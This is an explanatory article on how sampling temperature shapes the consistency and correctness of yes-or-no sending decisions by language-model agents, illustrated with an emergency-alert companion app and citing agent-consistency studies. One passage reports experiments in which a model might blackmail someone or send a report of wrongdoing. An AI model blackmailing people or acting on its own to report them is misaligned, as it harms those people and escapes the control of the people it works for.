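# Sampling temperature and the consistency of yes-or-no safety decisions by language-model agents

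## What does temperature control when an agent decides whether to send a message?

Sampling temperature is a number developers can set when they run a language model, an AI program that writes text one small piece at a time. It controls how much chance enters the choice of each piece. In a chatbot, this randomness mostly changes the wording of an answer. In an agent, a program in which the model's output triggers actions such as searching a database or sending an email, it can also change which action is taken. When the model answers yes or no to sending an important message, temperature affects how often the same facts lead the agent to send it on one run but not on the next.

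A user of a companion app for people who live alone might write that they fell, have felt dizzy ever since, and don't want to bother anyone. An agent reads the conversation and decides whether the app should alert the user's emergency contact. If the answer is yes, software texts the contact. If it is no, nothing happens. This yes-or-no choice is the agent's sending decision, and it can go wrong in two ways, which are rarely equally harmful. A false alarm is a message that should not have been sent, and a missed alert is a message that should have been sent but wasn't.

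OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a real feature close to this example. Adults can nominate someone who may hear from the company if they seem at serious risk of harming themselves. Automated monitoring flags the conversation, a small team of trained people reviews it, and only then does the contact get a brief notification, without any of the chat's content. Even with that review, OpenAI concedes that a notification may not always match what the person is going through. The companion app has no reviewer, so the word the model produces decides whether a message is sent, and it matters how the model arrives at that word.

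### From scores to a word

Software splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. "Yes" and "yes" are usually separate tokens, so the total probability of a yes is the sum of several tokens' probabilities.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, work through the calculation for a customer-support agent. The model first converts all the text it has received (instructions, conversation, anything the software has looked up) into a list of numbers that represents the context at the point where the next token will go. Every token in the vocabulary has a list of its own, which stays the same once training ends. The model multiplies the two lists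 entry by entry, adds up the products, and adds a constant that belongs to the token. The result is the token's logit, its raw score. In the toy case the context is (1.0, 0.5) and the list for "look up the order" is (2.0, 1.0), with a constant of zero, so the logit is 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5. By the same arithmetic "escalate the case" gets 1.35, "ask for clarification" gets 1.0 and "deny the request" gets −1.0. (Real action names usually take several tokens. The toy treats each as one.)

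Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities, and this is where temperature comes in. For a vocabulary of K tokens, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

where zᵢ is the token's logit, exp is the exponential function and T is the temperature. At T = 1 the logits go in unchanged. A value below 1 stretches the differences between them. The exponential turns a difference in scores into a ratio of probabilities, so the leading token pulls away from the rest quickly. A value above 1 shrinks the differences and gives the weaker tokens more of a chance. With the four logits above, the probabilities are:

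| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The lower three rows are Hydari and Iqbal's figures, written here as percentages; the row for 0.2 follows from the same formula.

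To draw one token, the software then lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudorandom number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains the number. Suppose the number is 0.70 and only the temperature changes, not the customer's message or the model's scores. At temperature 1, "look up the order" covers 0 to 0.637 and "escalate the case" covers 0.637 to 0.839, so the agent escalates. At temperature 0.5, "look up the order" covers 0 to 0.869, so the agent looks up the order.

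Temperature is applied only after the model has scored the tokens. It divides every logit by the same positive number, which doesn't change their order, so the token with the highest score at temperature 2 also has the highest score at 0.2. Lowering the temperature therefore cannot improve how the companion app's model interprets the conversation about the fall. If "no" scores higher than "yes" and the person does need help, a lower temperature makes the model give the wrong answer more often.

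### From a word to an action

The model outputs only text. A separate, ordinary program called the parser maps that text to an action. If the text is "yes", the parser calls the function that sends the message; otherwise it does nothing. Hydari and Iqbal describe this process as a loop. The model takes in the agent's current state and produces text, the parser turns the text into an action, the action goes to an external system, and the result becomes part of the state for the next round. A single token that differs between two runs can therefore change everything that follows. In the simplest version of the companion app, the loop runs once and the answer is one token long, so one random draw determines whether the app sends a message.

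Two runs can also differ for reasons other than the sampling draw. Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources of variation by layer, and temperature does not affect most of the layers. The app may retrieve last week's messages on one run and leave them out on another, so the model receives a different input. The parser may accept "Yes." but reject "Yes, probably", and then retry or fall back on a default. The messaging service may time out. A developer whose agent alerts the contact on Monday but not on Tuesday has to check these causes too before attributing the difference to temperature.

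### Greedy decoding and the other settings

Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing at random. People usually intend this when they set the temperature to 0. Using 0 in the formula would require dividing by zero, so programs treat it as a special case and skip the formula. The documentation of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, reads, "Zero means greedy sampling."

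Greedy decoding, the special case at temperature zero, also handles ties differently from the formula. As the temperature approaches zero, the formula puts all the probability on the top-scoring token, or splits it evenly if two tokens tie for the top score. Hydari and Iqbal note that greedy decoding typically picks whichever tied token comes first in the vocabulary. An exact tie between "yes" and "no" would thus produce the same answer every time because of vocabulary order, which has nothing to do with the person who fell. Exact ties are presumably rare. In practice, greedy decoding doesn't always give identical answers. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it and still saw results vary between runs.

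Three other settings often appear next to temperature. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, so a k of 1 amounts to greedy decoding. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, draws from the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If "yes" has a probability of 0.92 and p is 0.9, the group contains only "yes", and "no" can never be drawn. A random seed is the starting value for the generator that supplies the random-looking numbers used in sampling. On a machine the developer controls, the same seed and the same probabilities produce exactly the same draws. In *Create completion*, the reference page for an older interface, OpenAI offers only a "best effort" at repeatable output from a fixed seed and states that it does not guarantee determinism.

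### Where 0.2 comes from

Developers who want steady answers often choose a temperature of 0.2, probably because OpenAI has long used this number as its example. In *Create a model response*, the reference page for its current interface, OpenAI still gives 0.8 as an example of a higher value, which makes the output more random, and writes that "lower values like 0.2 will make it more focused and deterministic". The page for the older interface has the same wording. Both interfaces allow values from 0 to 2, so 0.8 is an odd example of a higher value. In *Temperature docs for 1 max vs 2 max*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user recalls that the range originally ended at 1 and suspects that the example dates from that time. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.2 is near the bottom and 0.8 is near the top.

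The same two values appear in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. Researchers looked for the temperature at which a model with 679 million parameters solved the most programming problems. The best temperature was 0.2 when the model had one attempt per problem, and 0.8 when it had 100 attempts and needed only one to be correct. The higher temperature probably helped because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. OpenAI's reference pages give no reason for their examples, so the match may be a coincidence.

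From there, others repeated the number. A popular user-written *Cheat Sheet* on the same forum recommends 0.2 for writing code and data analysis scripts, and a teaching page from the University of New Mexico uses it as an example of a low temperature. Research papers use it too. *Large Language Models for IT Automation Tasks* (2025) treats 0.2 as "near-deterministic". *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025) is closer to the companion app, since its models had to pick a label for each case, much as an agent picks yes or no. It used temperature 0 as its baseline and tried 0.2 as a setting that adds a little randomness while still heavily favouring the most probable answer.

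None of this is evidence about alerts. The only measured optimum in the list is for a small code-writing model from 2021. Whether a temperature of 0.2 is close to deterministic depends on the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no", which varies from one conversation to the next.

### Consistency, reliability and calibration

"Focused and deterministic" describes consistency, though readers can easily mistake it for a description of quality. An agent is consistent if it gives the same decision on the same case every time, whether or not the decision is right. If it reads the conversation about the fall a hundred times and always answers "no", it is perfectly consistent, even if the user has a head injury.

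Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency without regard to correctness. They run each task five times, take the share of successes p, and score the task as (2p − 1)². Five successes give a score of 1, and so do five failures. Three successes give 0.04. The score reflects only how predictable an agent is, which is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for a measure of good judgment.

Reliability asks for more: the right decision every time, including when the same case comes in different words. Suppose the agent alerts the contact when the user writes "I fell and I still feel dizzy" and stays silent at "took a tumble earlier, room won't stop spinning". It may give each answer without fail on every repetition and it is still unreliable, because the danger is the same in both. Rabanser and colleagues call this kind of steadiness prompt robustness, and found that models differ a good deal in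 how well they cope with a mere rephrasing of their instructions. (They use "reliability" as an umbrella term for consistency, robustness and predictability, and measure it separately from accuracy. In the sense used here, a reliable agent also has to be right.)

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and documented evidence. The companion app's developers would have to specify which situations call for an alert and whether the claim covers, for instance, users who write in a second language or joke about their health.

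An agent is well calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often the thing happens. Among all the conversations to which it assigns an 80% chance of real danger, about 80% should involve real danger. If only 30% do, the agent overstates the danger, and anyone who relies on its figures will send too many messages. An agent can be well calibrated without being consistent, and vice versa. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence that they had completed a task correctly, and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models while consistency had improved little.

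Calibration is also the property that a low temperature can most easily hide. If the model leans slightly toward "yes", a low temperature makes it answer "yes" on nearly every run. The person is in no more danger than before, and a developer who takes the identical answers as a sign that the model is sure is mistaking the effect of the temperature setting for confidence.

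## How much chance is left in a yes-or-no answer at temperature 0.2?

The amount of chance left depends on how close the model's probabilities for yes and no were before temperature scaling. For an agent that answers with a single token, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

Such one-token decisions are used in practice. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) studies decision models, which read a situation and a question once and return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four models classify 768 patients as HIGH or LOW risk for diabetes and took each answer from the next-token probabilities. The companion app also uses next-token probabilities, but draws a token from them at random.

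### Two options and one gap

Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only tokens with any real probability. The softmax formula then has two terms in its denominator:

p(yes) = exp(z_yes / T) / [exp(z_yes / T) + exp(z_no / T)]

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(z_yes / T) leaves

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T))

where the gap is the logit gap, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". Only the difference matters, so scores of 7.4 and 7.0 give the same result as 0.4 and 0. A gap of zero gives 50% at every temperature. A gap of 0.405 gives 60% at T = 1. At T = 0.2 the formula divides that gap by 0.2, which makes it about 2.03, and the probability of yes rises to 88%.

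The effect is easier to see in odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. The odds at temperature T are exp(gap / T), which equals the odds at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T. At T = 0.2, that is the fifth power. A 60% chance of yes at T = 1 means odds of 3 to 2, and the fifth power of 3/2 is about 7.6, which is again an 88% chance of yes.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) give the same rule in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* for a model that chooses between two bits. They point out that changing the temperature is equivalent to keeping it at 1 and using a model with a different level of confidence. For example, a model that assigns yes a probability of 60% and runs at temperature 0.2 produces the same mix of answers as one that assigns yes a probability of 88% and runs at temperature 1, so a developer who sees only the answers can't tell them apart.

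| Probability of yes at T = 1 | Logit gap | Probability of yes at T = 0.2 | Chance that two runs disagree, T = 1 | Chance that two runs disagree, T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 73% | 50% | 39% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 88% | 48% | 21% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 98.6% | 42% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 99.998% | 18% | 0.003% |

Below 50% the table works in mirror image, so a 40% chance of yes falls to 12%.

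### How often two runs disagree

If the probability of yes is p, two runs on the same case disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), since either run can be the one that gives yes. This assumes that each run gets a fresh random number, not a repeated seed. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) includes the general form for more than two possible answers, which is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

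In the 60% case, the lower temperature cuts disagreement from 48% of pairs to about 21%, but that is still a lot for an alert about a person who fell. In the 51% case, it barely reduces disagreement.

A test with more runs catches more flips, so a flip rate is close to meaningless without the number of runs. The chance of at least one flip in n runs is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ, which for the 60% case at 0.2 is 21% over two runs, 46% over five and 71% over ten. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) reran clinical agents five times on identical inputs. One model at a temperature of 0.7 placed a different set of orders at least once in all 43 of the task groups in which it ordered anything, while the average share of run pairs that differed was 78%. They report both figures because the share of pairs estimates the same quantity at any number of runs from two upward,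 while the "at least once" figure can only rise with more runs.

### Clear cases and near-ties

A temperature of 0.2 is near-deterministic for clear cases but not for close ones. If the model gives one answer more than about 72% of the time at T = 1, the other answer has less than a 1% chance at 0.2. If the leading answer has less than about 61% at T = 1, the other keeps at least a 10% chance. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power instead of the fifth, which leaves fewer close cases but doesn't eliminate them. An answer with a 60% chance at T = 1 rises to 98%, but one with a 51% chance rises only to 60%.

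How much this matters depends on how many conversations fall in the band, and the formula doesn't give that number. Most of them are presumably borderline cases. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), cases chosen because they had flipped before still had a flip rate of 62% at temperature 0.1, compared with 78% at temperature 1.

The companion app's conversation about the fall could easily be one of these. The user's dizziness is worrying, but the user is also writing coherent sentences and asking the app not to bother anyone.

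### What happens to the less likely answer

Raising the odds to the fifth power makes the less likely answer rarer, even when that answer is right. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 40% and the user has a head injury, the app alerts the contact on 40% of runs at T = 1, about 12% at T = 0.2, and none under greedy decoding.

The difference grows if the app checks more than once. Suppose it reads the conversation five times over an evening and the scores stay the same. The chance of at least one alert is 92% at T = 1 and 46% at 0.2. Under greedy decoding it is still zero, because every check gives the same answer. Repeated sampling gives the less likely answer more chances to appear whether or not it is correct, so a harmless conversation with a 40% chance of yes at T = 1 also has a 92% chance of causing at least one false alarm over five checks.

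The 40% is the chance that the model says yes, not the chance of danger. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, computed the same kind of two-option probability for seven models that label images, or images with text, as safe or unsafe. For a typical wording of the question, the models' average confidence in their answers exceeded their accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the test set. Geuter and colleagues also found overconfidence, especially in Google's Gemma models, and corrected it by dividing the logits by a number of at least 1, which pulls the probabilities toward the middle. Setting a temperature is the same operation, but a temperature of 0.2 has the opposite effect, because it multiplies the logits by five when they are often too extreme already.

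### From one case to a hundred thousand

Suppose the model gives "yes" a 10% chance at T = 1 in each of 100,000 conversations where nobody needs help. The app then sends about 10,000 false alarms. At T = 0.2, the fifth-power rule lowers the odds of "yes" from 1:9 to 1:59,049, and the expected number of false alarms drops to about 1.7.

This result depends on the chance of yes being 10% in every conversation. If 25,000 of the conversations have a 40% chance and the other 75,000 have almost none, the average is still 10%, and the app still sends about 10,000 false alarms at T = 1, but it sends about 2,900 at 0.2. A developer who knows only that one message in ten is wrong at T = 1 can't tell whether lowering the temperature to 0.2 will leave two false alarms, leave about three thousand, or increase the number. It increases errors in conversations where the model favours the wrong answer, with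 a 60% chance of a wrong message becoming 88%.

The same calculation applies to people who do need help. If 100,000 of them each write a message for which the model has a 10% chance of answering yes at T = 1, the app catches about 10,000 of them at that temperature and about two at T = 0.2.

### When the formula does not hold

When an answer has more than one token, temperature acts on each token as the model produces it. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that this differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose the app's model writes "Send" 40% of the time, "Do not send" 30% and "Do not alert" 30%. Both refusals begin with the token "Do", which has a 60% chance, so at temperature 0.2 the chance of "Send" falls to 12%, as in the one-token case. If temperature acted on whole answers, the refusals would count separately at 30% each, and the chance of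 "Send" would rise to 68%. An agent that reasons in writing before it decides differs even more from the one-token case, because the randomness enters during the reasoning. The decision token is nearly certain by the time the agent reaches it, as *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found.

The effect of top-p depends on whether the software applies it before or after temperature. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, report that three common programs for running models (Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang) apply temperature first, while llama.cpp applies top-p first by default. They studied high temperatures, where the order can determine whether the output is readable at all, but it also matters at 0.2. Suppose "yes" has 62% and "no" has 38% at T = 1, and top-p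 is 0.9. If temperature is applied first, "yes" rises to 92%, which exceeds the 90% threshold, so "no" is removed. If top-p is applied first, both tokens remain, and "no" keeps an 8% chance. With identical scores and settings, two runs would therefore disagree about one time in seven when top-p comes first, and never when temperature does. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for another of its interfaces, advises developers to change temperature or top-p but not both.

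The probability of a yes may be split among "Yes", "yes" and versions with a space in front. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the general problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Different wordings of one answer, such as "computer" and "PC", split its probability, so the answer can lose to a rival with only one wording. A temperature of 0.2 increases the effect of the split because it raises each token's probability to the fifth power separately. Below, the model gives yes a total of 60% at T = 1 and "No" the other 40%. Only the split between the two spellings of yes changes.

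| "Yes" at T = 1 | "yes" at T = 1 | Chance of either yes at T = 0.2 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 88% | always yes |
| 55% | 5% | 83% | always yes |
| 45% | 15% | 64% | always yes |
| 30% | 30% | 32% | always no |

In the last row, an app that would alert the contact on most runs at T = 1 sends no alert on most runs at 0.2, because an even split between two spellings divides the odds of yes by 16 at this temperature. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that other wordings cannot change the winner under greedy decoding if their total probability is smaller than the leading answer's margin over the runner-up. The 55/5 split meets this condition, since "Yes" leads "No" by 15 points and only 5 points lie elsewhere, but the 30/30 split does not.

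It isn't clear how often real models split their answers this evenly. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) reports that instruction-tuned models put almost all their probability on the offered options, but only when capitalised and spaced forms of each option are counted together. Tokens that match none of the options matter little at temperature 0.2, because a token with a twelfth of the top token's probability at temperature 1 falls to about a 250,000th of it. But a second spelling that is as likely as the first at temperature 1 is still as likely at 0.2.

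Researchers who read probabilities directly usually add together the probabilities of an answer's different spellings, as Liu and colleagues did for HIGH and LOW. To predict what an agent will do at temperature 0.2, a developer needs to raise each spelling's probability to the fifth power before adding. For the 30/30 split, a developer who adds first would predict a yes 88% of the time, but the agent will say yes 32% of the time.

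A developer can ban the extra spelling with OpenAI's logit bias setting, on models that accept it, but the ban doesn't transfer that spelling's probability to the other one. In the 30/30 case, banning "yes" leaves "Yes" at 30 against 40 for "No", and the chance of an alert at temperature 0.2 drops from 32% to 19%. Geuter and colleagues avoid the problem by labelling the options A and B, each a single token, and comparing only the scores of those two letters.

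## What changes when the agent reasons or acts before it answers?

When an agent reasons in writing or looks things up before it answers, most of the randomness comes from those earlier steps. Once the companion app's model has written that a fall followed by dizziness can mean a head injury and that someone should check on the user, "yes" may have a probability of 99.9%. Another run may start from the user's wish not to bother anyone and end in a "no" with an equally high probability. A developer who logs only the probability of the last token sees values near 100% on every run, even if the app alerts the contact on just 40% of them.

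### How a lower temperature can reverse the decision

Suppose the model reasons about the fall in one of three ways. With probability 0.40, it starts from the head injury and sends an alert. With probability 0.35, it starts from the user's clear writing, and with probability 0.25, from the request for privacy. In both of these cases, it sends no alert. Suppose also that each line of reasoning begins with a different token, and that this token almost completely determines the rest.

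At T = 1, the app sends an alert on 40% of runs. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.2 raises each probability to the fifth power, which gives 0.01024, 0.00525 and 0.00098. The first is 62% of the total, so the app sends an alert on 62% of runs. Greedy decoding always picks the first line because it is the most probable, so the app sends an alert on every run.

| Temperature | One-token answer, 40% yes at T = 1 | Three lines of reasoning, 40% lead to yes at T = 1 | Chance that two reasoning runs disagree |
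|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40% | 40% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 46% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 62% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 79% | 34% |
| Greedy | never | always | 0% |

The agent usually chooses silence at temperatures above about 0.38 and an alert below that. It is hardly more consistent at 0.2 than at 1, since two runs still disagree 47% of the time. Lowering the temperature can also shift the decision from an alert to silence. If the most likely line of reasoning led to silence and the other two to an alert, the app would alert the contact on 60% of runs at T = 1, on 38% at T = 0.2, and never under greedy decoding.

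These results depend on where the lines first differ. If the two lines that lead the app not to send share their first token, as "Do not send" and "Do not alert" did in the earlier example, the app sends on 12% of runs at T = 0.2 instead of 62%. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) points out that temperature does not account for how a choice affects the likelihood of what comes later. So two models that each send on 40% of runs at T = 1, for the same reasons, can send at very different rates at T = 0.2 because of a difference in phrasing. The developer therefore has to test the agent at the temperature it will use.

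### Where the reasoning forks

Real reasoning runs to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and most of them don't affect the outcome. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) calls a token a forking token if replacing it leads to a very different outcome. Researchers look for these tokens by cutting a text off at successive points, having the model finish it many times from each point, and counting the final answers. *Forking Fast* (2026) reports that the mix of answers stays the same or shifts slowly over long stretches and then changes sharply, sometimes after a single token.

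A model can be very unsure of its next token at a point that is not a fork, because the choice affects only the wording. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) follows one long solution to a geometry problem. In roughly the first quarter, the chance of reaching the right answer swung between 62% and 100% as the model set up a calculation, got it wrong and corrected it. After that the outcome was settled, but six of the ten points chosen for high next-token uncertainty were in this later part. A low temperature reduces variety both at forks and at points where only the wording is open, so an agent's explanations may become much more uniform while its decisions still vary.

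In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, whether to interview a job candidate, and kept eight prompts on which its answers varied. Its answers on these prompts averaged 46% yes, which isn't a typical rate because of how the prompts were selected. They then restarted the reasoning from each sentence and measured how the share of yes answers changed. Sentences that described the candidate's earlier job as more senior lowered that share.

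They also tested scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone or send a report of wrongdoing. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. Handwritten sentences changed the outcome little, but sentences that the model itself had produced at that point in the text had much larger effects, and some types eliminated the blackmail or the reporting. One sampled sentence can evidently determine whether a message goes out, though the temperature was 0.7, so the size of the effect at 0.2 is unknown.

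### The agent loop

Runs of an agent with tools can also diverge because what the agent writes determines what information it gets. Hydari and Iqbal describe a loop in which the result of each action becomes part of the state that the model uses to produce its next output.

Suppose the companion app can search the user's older messages before it decides. Two runs start in the same state, with the conversation about the fall, but their outputs differ by one word. The first run searches for "fall" and finds a message from March about a harmless stumble over a rug. The second searches for "dizzy" and finds a message from Monday mentioning dizziness and a new prescription for blood thinners. The two runs are now in different states. In the first, the user seems to be someone who trips now and then, and the model answers "no". In the second, a fall could cause dangerous bleeding, and the model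 answers "yes".

Both answers may be nearly certain, and both are reasonable given the information the model had. Only the choice of search word was close. If "fall" had a 55% chance and "dizzy" 45% at T = 1, then T = 0.2 makes it 73% to 27%. The lower temperature makes the app more consistent here because it searches for "fall" more often, and so misses the blood thinners more often.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded a real case of this kind with a programming agent. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same software bug produced 93 identical tokens, then diverged at the 94th. One continued with a plan to search for a certain piece of code, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run then searched a single file, put its correction in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right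 place and fixed the bug. Both runs used temperature 0, at which differences come from the computation on the server and not from sampling.

The case comes from a set of 60,000 runs in which three models each worked on 500 programming tasks, ten times per setting. Lower temperatures delayed the first difference between runs but did not prevent it. For DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first differing token rose from 5 at temperature 1.0 to 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 9 at temperature 0.6 to 32 at temperature 0. Even at temperature 0, runs typically diverged so early that nearly all of the agent's work came afterward.

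The effect of temperature on success depended on the model. In the simpler of two test set-ups, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 but 20.4% at 0. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### How consistent are agents?

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran each of four models ten times on each of 200 questions, all at a temperature of 0.7. The questions required combining facts from several articles. The agent could search for article titles, retrieve an article or finish with an answer. Mehta counted the different sequences of actions in each set of ten runs, and the average ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

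Llama's runs diverged by the second step on about half of the questions, while Claude's and GPT-5's did so on only 4% to 6%. When Llama's runs diverged that early, its answers were correct 72% of the time, compared with 86% when they diverged later. Mehta concludes that the first search query largely determines the rest of the run, as in the blood thinner example.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found a similar pattern in 1,140 runs with tools for email, calendars and other office work, all at temperature 1.0. About 60% of first differences between runs came within the first two steps, which is less striking given that even the hard tasks averaged only about three tool calls. Agents usually called the same tools in the same order but filled in details differently, such as the search terms or the text of an email. Those variations did not predict failure, but differences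 in which tools the agent called did. Whether an agent calls the email tool at all is a difference in which tools it calls.

Mehta also compared temperatures on a smaller sample of 20 questions, with five runs each. The table gives the average number of different action sequences in five runs, so 1.0 means all five sequences were the same.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
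| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

No model's accuracy changed by more than two percentage points. For three of the four models, 0.3 was much closer to 0.7 than to 0, or there was little difference to begin with. Only Llama became clearly steadier between 0.7 and 0.3. Mehta didn't test 0.2, and 20 questions are too few to settle much, but the numbers give no support to the idea that a low temperature above zero makes an agent's path nearly deterministic. (Gemini at first gave the same sequence on over 99% of runs at 0.7, because the service did not fully apply the temperature until Mehta also set top-p to 0.95.)

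An agent can take different steps and still reach the same decision. The clinical study by Bellibatlu and colleagues is more relevant to whether an agent sends a message, because it measured whether agents took an action. They counted the tasks on which an agent placed a medical order in some of five identical runs but not in others, leaving out tasks on which it never placed an order. For Qwen3-4B, this happened on none of 20 tasks at temperature 0.05 and on 4 of 20 at 0.7. For Llama-3.1-8B, it happened on 1 of 21 and 26 of 43 at the same temperatures. A near-zero temperature therefore removed almost all flips of this kind in these two small models.

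Some of that consistency came from runs in which the agent repeatedly ordered nothing. Llama placed at least one order on 43 of the 50 tasks at temperature 0.7 but on only 21 at 0.05. Ordering nothing was sometimes correct, so the lower number isn't bad in itself, but five runs without an order look equally consistent whether or not the patient needed one. Some missing orders also resulted from formatting errors rather than a different decision. On each of three tasks, Qwen made a referral in four runs, but in the fifth it wrote the request in a broken format and repeated the error when it retried.

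### Were consistent runs more often correct?

In Mehta's study, models were more accurate on questions where their runs varied less. When a model's ten runs on a question took at most two different paths, its accuracy was 82% to 87%, depending on the model. When they took four or more, it was 41% to 65%. Part of this gap arises because easy questions tend to produce answers that are both consistent and correct. Adjusting for difficulty weakened the link between consistency and accuracy for three of the models and eliminated it for Claude.

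Each model was also consistently wrong on between 5.5% and 10% of the questions. These questions accounted for 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's. Repeated runs may therefore reveal fewer of a model's mistakes as it becomes more consistent.

Khatchadourian (2026) reports less favourable results for finance agents in *Replayable Financial Agents*, which covers 4,705 runs of seven models at temperature 0 on three tasks of 50 cases each. Repeatability matters in finance because firms may have to show a regulator that their system would make the same decision again. In one task, which resembles the companion app's, the agent reads an alert about a suspicious transaction, consults up to three tools, and then escalates the alert, dismisses it or investigates further. The results for the six models that used the tools were as follows.

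| Model | Alerts with the same decision on every run | Alerts with the same tool calls on every run | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 86% | 92% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 44% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 44% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 41% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68% | 66% | 52% |

Qwen was perfectly repeatable largely because it answered "investigate" on 76% of alerts, regardless of their content. The correct decision was "dismiss" for 25 of the 50 alerts, so a program that dismissed everything would have scored 50%, which is higher than four of these six models scored. The Claude models often reached the same decision through different steps, which may satisfy an auditor who checks only the outcome but not one who wants to replay the steps. The first column also favors the models reached over the internet, here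 Claude and Gemini, because they got as few as three runs per alert, compared with up to eight for the local models.

Across 21 combinations of model and task, Khatchadourian detected no correlation between repeatability and accuracy. The estimated correlation was −0.11, but the data are consistent with values from −0.49 to 0.31, so a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible.

The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Mehta compared questions within one model, where disagreement between runs often means the question is hard. Khatchadourian compared whole models and tasks, where an agent can score high on consistency by giving the same answer to everything. If runs disagree about a particular conversation, the companion app's developers have reason to distrust the answer, but they shouldn't choose a model because its overall consistency score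 is high.

### Asking the same question all day

Some agents run on a schedule. If the companion app rereads the conversation every hour, it makes 24 sending decisions a day. Suppose the user is fine and each check has a 1% chance of sending a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over the day is

1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21%

and over a week of 168 checks it is about 82%. To keep the daily chance at 1%, each check would need a false-alarm chance of about 0.04%, or one in 2,400.

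A 1% chance of a "yes" per check can arise in an ordinary conversation, because a one-token "yes" with a 28% chance at T = 1 still has about a 1% chance at T = 0.2.

The calculation requires the checks to be independent. They are if every check gets the same input and a fresh random number, and nothing carries over from earlier checks. They aren't under greedy decoding or with a fixed seed, which makes the checks "one draw repeated", as Bellibatlu and colleagues put it.

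It also fails if the 1% is an average over users with different rates. Suppose one conversation in ten has a 10% chance of a false alarm at each check and the others have none. The average per check is still 1%, but only about 9% of users get a false alarm over the day. If one conversation in a hundred sets off a false alarm at every check, only 1% of users get any, and they get 24 each. In both cases the expected total is still 24 false alarms per hundred users per day, but fewer users get them than if every conversation had a 1% chance at each check.

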